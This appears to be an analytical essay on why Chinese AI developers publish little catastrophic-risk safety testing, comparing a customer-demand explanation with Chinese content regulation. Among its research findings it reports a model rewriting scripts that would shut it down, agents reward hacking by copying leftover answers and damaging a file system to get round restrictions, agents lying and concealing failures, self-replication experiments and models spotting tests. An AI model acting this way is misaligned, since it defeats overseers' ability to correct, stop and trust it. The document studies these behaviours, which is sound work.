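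Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes similar work by a major state-affiliated think tank, which tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of a very capable AI system, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. If developers share that view, they would probably do some private work on cyberattacks and very little on loss of control.

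Companies also publish some relevant results without calling them safety results, as Moonshot did with K2.5's CyberGym score. The score shows that Moonshot could run the test, but not that anyone there had decided what score would be too high.

### What DeepSeek tested on R1

DeepSeek released its safety tests of R1 about eight months after the model itself, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The tests compare R1 with American and Chinese models on public safety benchmarks, on DeepSeek's own set of harmful questions, in many languages and under jailbreaks.

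DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as considerably safer with the filtering system from its hosted service. That system checks a user's request for risky keywords and then passes suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. Anyone who downloaded R1 in January got it without this system, and DeepSeek recommended that people who deploy the weights build a similar one.

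These tests mostly measure whether R1 refuses, not how much it could help someone who gets past the refusals. HarmBench, one of the public benchmarks, includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, so the work partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. According to the paper, a jailbroken R1 might also produce plans for making explosives, and its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. A dangerous-capability evaluation would focus on measuring how much R1 helps with such plans. For example, evaluators could give two groups of chemistry students the same planning task, let one group use R1 without its refusals, and have specialists compare the plans.

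Peer review seems to have prompted this disclosure and others. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, citing the paper's supplement, quotes DeepSeek's statement that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A journal's referees are neither customers nor regulators, so the episode doesn't fit neatly under any of the four explanations. It suggests that writing up safety tests did not take DeepSeek much effort, and that for eight months nobody with enough influence had asked it to.

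In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had also privately evaluated its models for frontier risks, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks or self-replicate (copy themselves to another machine and run there). This is weak evidence of how much testing DeepSeek did, because the report relied on an unnamed source and DeepSeek did not publish the results. A source friendly to the company might describe a few hours of testing in the same way as a six-month programme.

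If the report is right, it is evidence against the strong form of the claim about commercial demand, and in one respect it is stronger evidence than a publication would be. A company might publish a safety test to impress buyers, but it must have had another reason to run a test that buyers never heard about, such as its researchers' curiosity, a request from officials, or fear of what the model might do. I would not put much weight on a single anonymous source, though it is enough that we can't safely say DeepSeek did no catastrophic-risk testing before 2026.

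### The promises of 2024

Companies also made public promises about these risks, which can be compared with what they later published. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to identify red lines (capabilities or risks they would not accept) and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

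In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort, and CAICT announced the pledge. The signatories promised to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security.

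Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. He argued that the Chinese text is so close to the Seoul text, sometimes word for word, that its drafters probably worked from it. China did something similar in 2023, when it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit. On this reading, a Chinese version of a foreign idea makes the idea respectable at home and wider agreement easier to reach.

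Singer also noted that the Seoul text is built around red lines, while the Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure and on releasing open-source models safely. He suggested that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to lift the economy and wanted to avoid another crackdown on technology companies.

Colville disputed the consensus, arguing that people who read the pledge as a promise about catastrophic risk have overlooked what "AI safety" means in Chinese regulation. The content standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 signatories had input into those standards. Drafting began by February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed. Colville also asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models replied with statements about the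 government's care for ethnic cultures and recommended no programmes. Alibaba's recommended some, but surrounded them with similar statements.

Colville is right that the word "safety" does not show what a company has promised to do, but his evidence does not settle what the pledge covers. The standards came from the internet regulator and the pledge from an alliance under a different ministry. A company can help the regulator write political tests while promising the alliance that it will look for cyber risks. The answers about Uyghur culture show that the companies do content compliance, which is consistent with Singer's view. Singer's evidence is also limited, because similar wording shows what the drafters had read, not what the companies did afterwards. Colville and Singer could largely agree that the pledge covers both kinds of safety and that signatories have much stronger reasons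 to carry out the political kind.

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to produce their safety policies, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Zhipu missed the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, compared the published policies of 12 companies that year, none of them Chinese. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled during 2025 to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, so Zhipu had examples to work from. Zhipu has become more open than its Chinese peers in other ways, however, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

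The December 2024 pledge is harder to judge because it sets no capability thresholds that an outsider could check. DeepSeek's jailbreak tests of R1 appear to meet the red-teaming commitment at least partly. The record on openness to the public is poor. At least five of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count had signed the pledge, and 93% of the reasoning models in that count, most of which came out after the pledge, had no published safety results. The companies may have told the government more, since the pledge also covers openness to officials.

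For DeepSeek and Zhipu, at least, signing a pledge was a poor indicator of how much safety work the company did. DeepSeek did not sign when the alliance reissued its pledge in 2025, but it published the R1 tests that year and was reportedly running its private tests by then. Zhipu signed at Seoul and then missed the deadline.

### Testing from outside

Because the companies release their weights, other people can test the models without permission. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, does this through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform assesses Chinese and American models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

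Concordia gives each model a Risk Index in each area, which combines benchmarks of what the model can do with benchmarks of how safely it behaves. If a new model knows much more virology than its predecessor but refuses dangerous requests equally often, its biological index goes up. If the developer then trains it to refuse more reliably, the index comes down, although the model knows as much virology as before. Readers therefore need the separate capability and safety scores to tell which of the two caused a change in the index.

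The monitor's early results appear in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which reports how far the highest index on record rose over a year:

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures track the riskiest model to date, so they can never fall, and a single careless release can raise them. Results for each model family are more useful for comparing developers. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, it spiked early and then declined, including in cyberattacks.

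Those declines are some of the better evidence of unpublished work. The Chinese models were becoming more capable over this period, which by itself would have raised the index, so the most likely reason it fell is that their safeguards improved. That would mean the developers had done something about dangerous requests without publishing it. They may not have had a dedicated programme, because training a model to refuse harmful requests in general would probably lower its index for cyberattacks too, and a company might do that just to avoid embarrassment.

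Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This split makes sense given how developers train models. Misuse usually begins with a request, and developers can train models to refuse it with the same methods they use to make them polite. Refusal training does little to prevent loss of control, which concerns what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. The report also covers American models and its finding concerns frontier models in general, so it is weak grounds for blaming Chinese companies in particular.

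Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with earlier rises of 17 to 50% in a year, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of this much larger increase could come from changes in the tests between versions, since harder tests can reveal differences that older ones missed. But an increase is consistent with the rapid growth in what models could do with software tools during those months.

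Outside testing only partly replaces testing by the developer. Concordia can test an open-weight model after its release, which is too late for a bad result to prevent downloads. It can't examine models that a company uses only internally, or what a model did during training. If Concordia finds a problem, the developer still decides whether to spend money on fixing it.

### Who writes the research papers

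China produces a good deal of research on these risks. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months before its publication. Their topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing models for signs of power-seeking. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of the papers.

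University groups at Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan, together with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, have been prominent in this field, and the four companies much less so. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a December 2024 study by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, is an example of a university testing a company's model. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Qwen2.5 succeeded in 90% of trials and Llama 3.1 in 50%. Because the models were following instructions, the study measures their ability to replicate and not their inclination, but it is still the sort of dangerous-capability evaluation that a frontier safety framework would require.

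A count of Chinese papers is weak evidence of what the companies' customers pay for, because universities and state laboratories are largely publicly funded and would do much of this research even if Qwen had no customers. The papers do make it harder to argue that Chinese developers had never come across the ideas, because Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua and the companies recruit from the same departments that produce the research.

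The companies' own research tends to address problems that matter for both catastrophic risk and product quality. In October 2026 Concordia's newsletter covered how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking by agents. A reward-hacking agent might delete a failing test instead of repairing the code, which is a nuisance to the programmer who pays for it. Researchers who worry about loss of control study the same behaviour, because the agent has found a way to satisfy its overseer without doing what the overseer wanted. Either concern would give DeepSeek good reason to work on this, so the research counts as published work on a relevant problem but is weak evidence of the company's motives.

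## The case that customer demand explains the pattern

According to this explanation, the four companies did the safety work that customers would pay for. A customer can tell within minutes whether a model follows instructions, and one offensive answer can spread across social media within hours. Both affect sales, so companies spend money on both. If someone planned a biological attack with a model's help, most of the victims would not be customers of its developer, so they could not have put pressure on it by withholding purchases. If they sued afterwards, the company could pay them no more than its assets were worth.

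The explanation does not require managers to be reckless. They only have to weigh costs against revenue, as managers do in most industries.

### Where the argument comes from

Economists who study accidents worked out the general argument decades ago, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies it to AI developers. The article distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. For example, a coding agent's bug that brings down a client's systems hurts a customer, while a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes hurts people with no connection to the developer.

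Buyers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, so a firm has some reason to protect its customers even where the courts are weak. Its main reason to protect outsiders is the fear of paying damages, which bankruptcy limits. Economists call a firm *judgment-proof* when its assets would not cover the harm it could cause. Trout cites research on oil drilling and other environmental hazards as strong evidence that being judgment-proof makes firms less careful.

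Competition adds to the problem because safety research costs a lot before it earns anything, and rivals can use published results for free. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could gain from the compulsory insurance the article proposes, but the underlying theory is much older than the company.

AI safety researchers have separately argued over whether companies needed any encouragement to adopt preference tuning. Paul Christiano led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference tuning. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he told critics who thought this work had sped up dangerous AI that other people would have developed RLHF, or a cruder method that worked about as well, without him. One critic responded that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck, and gave the example of Sydney, the early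 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious for its hostility to users. As the critic understood it, Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and the result was "economically unviable".

Both of them assumed that companies would pay to stop a chatbot from alarming its users, which is the weak form of the claim about demand. Christiano is hard to cite for a stronger claim, because he also thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. Neither was trying to show that companies would pay for nothing else.

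### A safeguard that is not worth buying

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is ten times its cost. A company with $5 billion to lose would bear only that much of the damage, so its own expected benefit is 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million, which is half the safeguard's cost. Preference tuning that costs $10 million and earns $30 million leaves the company $20 million better off. The company will therefore buy the tuning and turn down the safeguard, even if it can afford both.

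As Trout notes, having limited assets also makes precautions slightly cheaper, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money spent on them anyway. If the chance of disaster is about 1%, the safeguard effectively costs this company $9.9 million instead of $10 million. The discount would change its decision only if disaster were more likely than not.

Companies could do better by acting together. Suppose a disaster at one developer would discredit the whole industry and cost each of ten companies $5 billion. The safeguard would then be worth $50 million to the ten combined, and they could split its cost at $1 million each. But each would prefer the others to pay, which is one reason Trout favours a specialised insurer that covers all the major developers.

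The $5 billion company in the example resembles Zhipu at its listing. China Daily (2026) put Zhipu's market value at HK$57.89 billion, or about $7.4 billion, on its first day of trading in January 2026. Its shares had cost HK$116.20 in the initial offering. By July, Zhipu was selling new shares for between HK$1,588 and HK$1,698, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). If the number of existing shares had not changed much, the company was worth roughly $90 billion at those prices.

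| Company | What its owners could lose | Value to them of the $10 million safeguard | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company in the example | $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| Zhipu, January 2026 | $7.4 billion | $7.4 million | No |
| Zhipu, July 2026 | About $90 billion | About $90 million | Yes |

On this arithmetic, Zhipu should have become much more interested during 2026 in preventing disasters, even if no customer had asked it to. The dangerous-capability tests of GLM-5.3, the model it announced in August, fit that prediction. But GLM-5.3 was also much better than its predecessors at cybersecurity tasks, which gave Zhipu a reason to test it regardless of its share price.

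The table also assumes that the company would always be blamed. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker downloaded the weights and ran them privately. If they could trace only one such disaster in ten to the model responsible, the safeguard would be worth about $9 million to Zhipu even at the July price, and would again not be worth buying. Publishing weights therefore weakens a developer's incentive to prevent misuse, as well as making misuse harder to stop.

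Alibaba doesn't fit the part of the argument about limited assets. It had far more to lose than Zhipu did in January, but it released Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report or model card. Either Alibaba thought a disaster very unlikely, or it expected not to be blamed for one, or what a company stands to lose affects its decisions less than one would expect from the arithmetic.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

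The example assumes that customers pay for preference tuning and not for the safeguard. Some of the most direct evidence about what customers pay for comes from Zhipu and MiniMax, which had to describe their customers and risks to investors before listing in Hong Kong. A company preparing to list wants to attract investors, but it can get into legal trouble for hiding a serious risk.

Zhipu told investors that safety was one of the main things it competed on, along with the scope and performance of its services and user experience. The advantages it described suggest that by safety it meant accurate answers and control over data. It advertised that GLM-4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers of any Chinese model in a September 2025 ranking, and it offered to install models on customers' own machines so that they could keep control of sensitive data. The major risks it listed included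 changing regulation, dependence on outside suppliers of computing power, intellectual property disputes, and strong competitors, but not mass harm caused with its models.

In MiniMax's fuller account, business customers wanted models they could adapt to their own data, lower costs, faster responses, agents that could use tools, and better privacy, security and control of data. MiniMax said these trends were leading developers to keep investing in several things, including alignment and safety features, so the company itself came close to stating the weak form of the claim. The security these customers wanted was protection for themselves, to satisfy regulators and their own internal controls.

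When MiniMax described what could go wrong, it treated safety mostly as a legal and reputational risk. Users might create illegal or obscene content, the authorities might then order MiniMax to withdraw features, and unreliable answers might drive customers away. Harm to outsiders can evidently cost a developer money in these ways, and MiniMax had already faced legal action. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, acting as outsiders rather than customers, sued it in September 2025 over film characters that appeared in its video generator's output. MiniMax told investors that the damages claim could reach $75 million, more than its revenue for the first nine months of that year.

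Outsiders can put pressure on a developer if, like film studios, they know who harmed them, can prove it and can afford lawyers. Nobody knows in advance who would die in an engineered epidemic, and a lawsuit afterwards would come too late to make the developer pay for safeguards against it.

Zhipu's plans for the money it raised also offer some support for the demand explanation. According to etnet, a Hong Kong financial site, Zhipu expected net proceeds of HK$4.17 billion. It planned to spend 70% on research and development for its models and 10% each on its platform, on partnerships and investments, and on working capital. Safety was not listed separately, though it could have been part of the research budget. That budget was about $370 million, so the $10 million safeguard would have taken less than 3% of it. Zhipu could therefore have afforded the safeguard, and the demand explanation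 is that it had no financial reason to buy it.

This evidence supports the weak form of the claim well and the strong form only moderately. In a private contract that investors never see, a bank might ask for proof of resistance to cyberattacks. But if many customers were asking for dangerous-capability evaluations, Zhipu would have had good reason to advertise that it could supply them, as it did with its low rate of invented answers.

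### DeepSeek before and after outside funding

DeepSeek does not fit this explanation well. Backed by a hedge fund, it had no outside investors to satisfy until June 2026, and it charged very little. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, describes DeepSeek's V4 as comparable to GPT-5.5 on many tasks at a cost hundreds of times lower. If commercial pressure had been the main obstacle to catastrophic-risk work, DeepSeek should have done noticeably more of that work than its rivals.

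Apart from the R1 safety tests that peer review prompted, DeepSeek published about as little on safety as the other developers did. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety before launch.

Defenders of the demand explanation can reply that DeepSeek was in the market all along, since it sold access to its models, rewarded R1 for being helpful, and won users with low prices. These facts show only that DeepSeek had customers, and a company with a patient founder and a hedge fund behind it can ignore what its customers want.

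A better reply is that the demand explanation depends on nobody paying for catastrophic-risk work, and nobody starts paying for it just because a company doesn't need customers. A laboratory that doesn't need to please buyers works on whatever interests the people in charge. Liang was interested in building more capable models, so DeepSeek worked on that. This reply is convincing, but it makes demand only part of the explanation. Demand can explain why the market did not push DeepSeek into catastrophic-risk work, but the founder's priorities explain why DeepSeek did not do it anyway.

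DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 does not prove that it is an ordinary commercial company. According to ETO, the June round raised 50 billion yuan, including 30 billion from large institutions, among them the Chinese government. But Liang kept control, so investors gained little formal power to make him put products first. More importantly, the money arrived after the period of silence that it is supposed to explain.

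DeepSeek did more about catastrophic risk after it took the money. It paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to produce the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and had no say over the tests or the findings. The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It was published on 26 November, a week before DeepSeek's own risk policy.

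Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, and that it was substantially safer than the April version. But determined attempts to get around the model's refusals lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In 40% of the relevant test cases without added guardrails, and 12% with them, the model rewrote scripts that would have shut it down.

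The assessment shows that DeepSeek will now pay for work on mass harm, which counts against the strong form of the claim as applied to late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about demand in general, because several parties might have wanted it. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Office selected Concordia in 2026 for a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. DeepSeek may therefore have had European customers in mind, in which case a regulator had created the demand. Its new investors may have asked for the assessment. Or DeepSeek, like Zhipu by July, may simply have had more to lose once investors valued it so highly.

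### When customers pay for reliability

What customers want and what outsiders need, treated separately so far, overlap more for an agent than for a chatbot that writes emails. A company that leaves an agent working on its software overnight can't check every step, so it needs the agent to admit when it has failed, use only the files it has permission to use, and stop when told. Researchers who worry about loss of control want the same things.

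Current agents often fall short of this. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reported that agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had lied about their own capabilities, and that agents built on Chinese models had concealed failures and got round restrictions. Customers would regard all of these as defects. If they will pay to have them fixed, commercial demand may fund some research on deception and control, contrary to the strong form.

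DeepSeek's research on reward hacking is the best example. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Liang co-wrote, describes the platform on which the company trains and tests its agents. A single unit of the platform runs about three million sandboxes a day. Some of the agents inside them cheated by searching the system for leftover answers or looking for finished solutions on the internet. After DeepSeek restricted their access, one agent trying to get round the restrictions damaged a file system so badly that it shut down.

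DeepSeek responded by limiting the files, internal channels and network services that each agent can reach. Huang and colleagues write that these controls address only part of the problem. They give practical reasons for the controls. An agent that copies an answer earns the same reward as one that works it out, so training encourages copying and test scores become misleading. Agents can also break machines that other tasks are using. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on another agentic model, gives similar reasons for similar measures. Its developers remove leaked solutions before training, block forbidden actions while the agent works, and discard records of confirmed cheating.

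DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) presented the findings as a challenge for model development, but they also bear on loss of control. The objection is therefore partly right. Commercial developers will fund some research relevant to loss of control, and probably more as agents take on longer tasks.

DeepSeek's controls keep an agent away from the answers but don't make it less inclined to look for them. Blocking access is enough for a valid training run, but it offers less protection once the agent is working on a customer's computers, where DeepSeek does not set the permissions.

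Customers will also pay mainly to remove the deception they catch. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test would satisfy most of them. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro frequently recognised some standard tests as tests, including one for resistance to shutdown, and therefore advised caution in interpreting those results. A developer that wanted to know how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test would have to do further research, and few customers would notice if the developer skipped it.

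Misuse puts the interests of customers and outsiders in direct conflict, because the customer may be the one causing harm. Concordia found that V4 Pro can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Criminals would value a more reliable version as much as honest security engineers would.

If demand for reliable agents strongly encouraged work on control, models should have become less prone to loss of control as companies began to sell agents. Concordia's monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 instead showed progress on misuse but not on loss of control. But one quarter is a short time, and improvements in training may take longer to show up in tests.

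### What the explanation predicts

Only the demand explanation makes catastrophic-risk work depend on what buyers require. Suppose a large bank refused to use any model without a published dangerous-capability evaluation. If demand explains the pattern, its suppliers would soon produce one, even though their staff, models and Chinese law had not changed. The bank might also get a document if the companies had neglected this work because of their founders' beliefs or because their models were too weak to be dangerous, but they would then do little beyond what the contract required.

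If customer demand explains the pattern, developers with more demanding customers should also do more about safety. Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025, whereas Moonshot sells many of its subscriptions to individuals. Zhipu has generally been more open about safety, which fits the explanation. But Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments and came out of a university, so we can't tell from these two companies whether demand or ideas explain the difference.

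The explanation also predicts that developers will neglect protections that still work after someone modifies an open-weight model. People often download weights to change them, and a model that resists changes is a worse product for them. V4 Pro fits this prediction. Concordia AI found that it broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded API. Chinese regulation could also explain this result, however, because filing applies to public services and not to downloaded weights.

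Comparisons with developers outside China are more useful. If demand is the main cause, companies such as Mistral, xAI and Meta should show a similar gap wherever their customers ask for similar things, despite having different regulators.

Finally, a company that responds only to customer demand should have no reason to make its product worse for paying customers to protect outsiders. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had made Kimi less useful for cyberattacks. Legitimate security testers pay for many of the same skills, so Moonshot probably gave up some sales. Unless it expected to make up for those sales by attracting more cautious customers, it must have had a reason other than customer demand.

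## The case that Chinese regulation explains the pattern

According to this explanation, the four companies did the safety work that the Chinese state checks. A company can't launch a chatbot in China until regulators accept its answers on politics, and it can lose the service later if those answers become unacceptable. The launch rules don't require proof that a model can't help someone make a pathogen. A company that worked mainly to avoid penalties would therefore comply thoroughly with the content rules and do little work on catastrophic risks, whatever its customers wanted.

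### From training to penalties

The main law is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and universities that build a model but don't offer it to the public there, so a developer can train and test a model privately without involving the regulator.

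Once a company plans a public service, it must use training data from lawful sources and respect copyright and personal information. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The company must also take steps against discrimination and avoid endangering other people's physical or mental health.

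Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes all the usual chatbots. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes two stages. The first is an algorithm registration inherited from earlier rules on recommendation systems, and is largely a formality. In the second, which is harder, the developer submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) test access to the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the developer retrains the model and they test it again.

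One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail this process, because it can always adjust the model and reapply, though some companies may repeat this for a long time. Scholars disagree about whether to call the process a registration or a licence. "Licence" seems the better word, since the CAC can keep a service offline until it is satisfied. The CAC does not publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was its top priority.

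Most serious applicants seem to get through, though the CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a failure rate. It had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 748 services by the end of 2025, the latter according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is 497 filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model. The average filing in Beijing now takes two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

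After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report it. The provider must also restrict and report users who break the law with its service, and keep records. This duty would cover someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack, but only once the provider had noticed. Penalties include warnings, orders to fix the problem and suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

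The Interim Measures also let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A Chinese user who dislikes evasive answers can't easily switch to an American chatbot, and every lawful Chinese rival has the same duties, so a developer loses few customers at home by complying with the content rules.

### What the security standard measures

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, sets the numerical safety thresholds for models that the Interim Measures leave out. It took effect in November 2025. The standard is officially only recommended, but companies treat it as a requirement because providers have to submit the keyword lists and test questions it describes when they file, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that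 drafted it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five categories and sets a minimum amount of testing material for each.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | None | 20 |
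| Other people's rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | None | 20 |
| Sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and the question bank at least 2,000. The minimums for individual risks total only 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so the developer decides what the other 7,500 keywords and 870 questions cover. A developer could use all 870 questions for weapons and cyberattacks, but the standard doesn't require any on those topics. Mass harm has no category of its own, so a question about nerve agents might count under terrorism or under danger to health, depending on who wrote the bank.

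A developer also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and must cover all 17 risks in the first two categories. The other contains questions the model should answer, including ordinary ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. The standard also requires developers to drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the remaining data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

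Most of these figures come from an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud helped TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, write it. Unlike the newer text, it included an instruction for providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The instruction had no test or pass mark attached.

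According to Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the clause disappeared from the draft national standard in May 2024. The final version did not restore it. The drafters almost certainly knew about the subject, since one of them is named Pan Xudong, presumably the Fudan researcher who had reported in December 2024 that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could copy itself.

### One assessment worked through

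Imagine a developer about to file a text chatbot. It draws questions at random from its banks, in the smallest samples the standard allows, and gets these results:

| Test | Sample | Count | Rate | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 | 938 | 93.8% | At least 90% |
| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 | 921 | 92.1% | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | 288 | 96% | At least 95% |
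| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | 12 | 4% | At most 5% |

The chatbot passes all four tests. It would have failed the third with four fewer refusals and the fourth with four more.

Together, the two refusal tests rule out the simplest way to keep a chatbot out of political trouble, which is to block every message that touches on Chinese history or government. If 60 of the 300 ordinary questions concern those subjects, the chatbot would refuse at least 20% of the 300 and fail. It has to talk about China's political system, and its answers have to count as safe. The standard therefore pushes developers to teach a model the approved account as well as when to refuse.

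Suppose 20 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank ask for help with dangerous pathogens and the model answers all of them in full. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these questions. Those answers would lower the model's score by about one percentage point, and it could still score 93.8%, since the standard sets no minimum score for any single risk.

The same arithmetic formally applies to politics. A model that failed all 50 questions on subversion would lose about 2.5 points. But the refusal bank must also cover subversion, and officials then question the model themselves. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, that provincial regulators often expect more than the standard requires. NetEase suggests preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. Officials would probably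 confront a developer whose model barely passed on politics, but they might not do so over pathogens, because nobody in the process is responsible for asking about them.

The tests are also fairly undemanding. The developer runs them itself, using plain questions and answers. Bit Wise points out that the tests don't require anyone to try to trick the model, as a person seeking dangerous help would do after a first refusal.

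### The effect on answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and contained more inaccuracies. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality or caution doesn't fully explain it.

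All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This suggests that Chinese models don't refuse more only because they repeat the censored Chinese web pages they learned from. If that were the only reason, asking in English should have removed much more of the gap. DeepSeek also found that safety training made R1 refuse some Chinese factual questions, which suggests that developers deliberately train models to refuse.

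The US government has tested for slant as well as refusal. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI exports, so it had some stake in the result, though Pan and Xu's findings are consistent with it. CAISI ran the downloadable weights on its own servers, so the slant was in the models and not only in the filters on DeepSeek's website.

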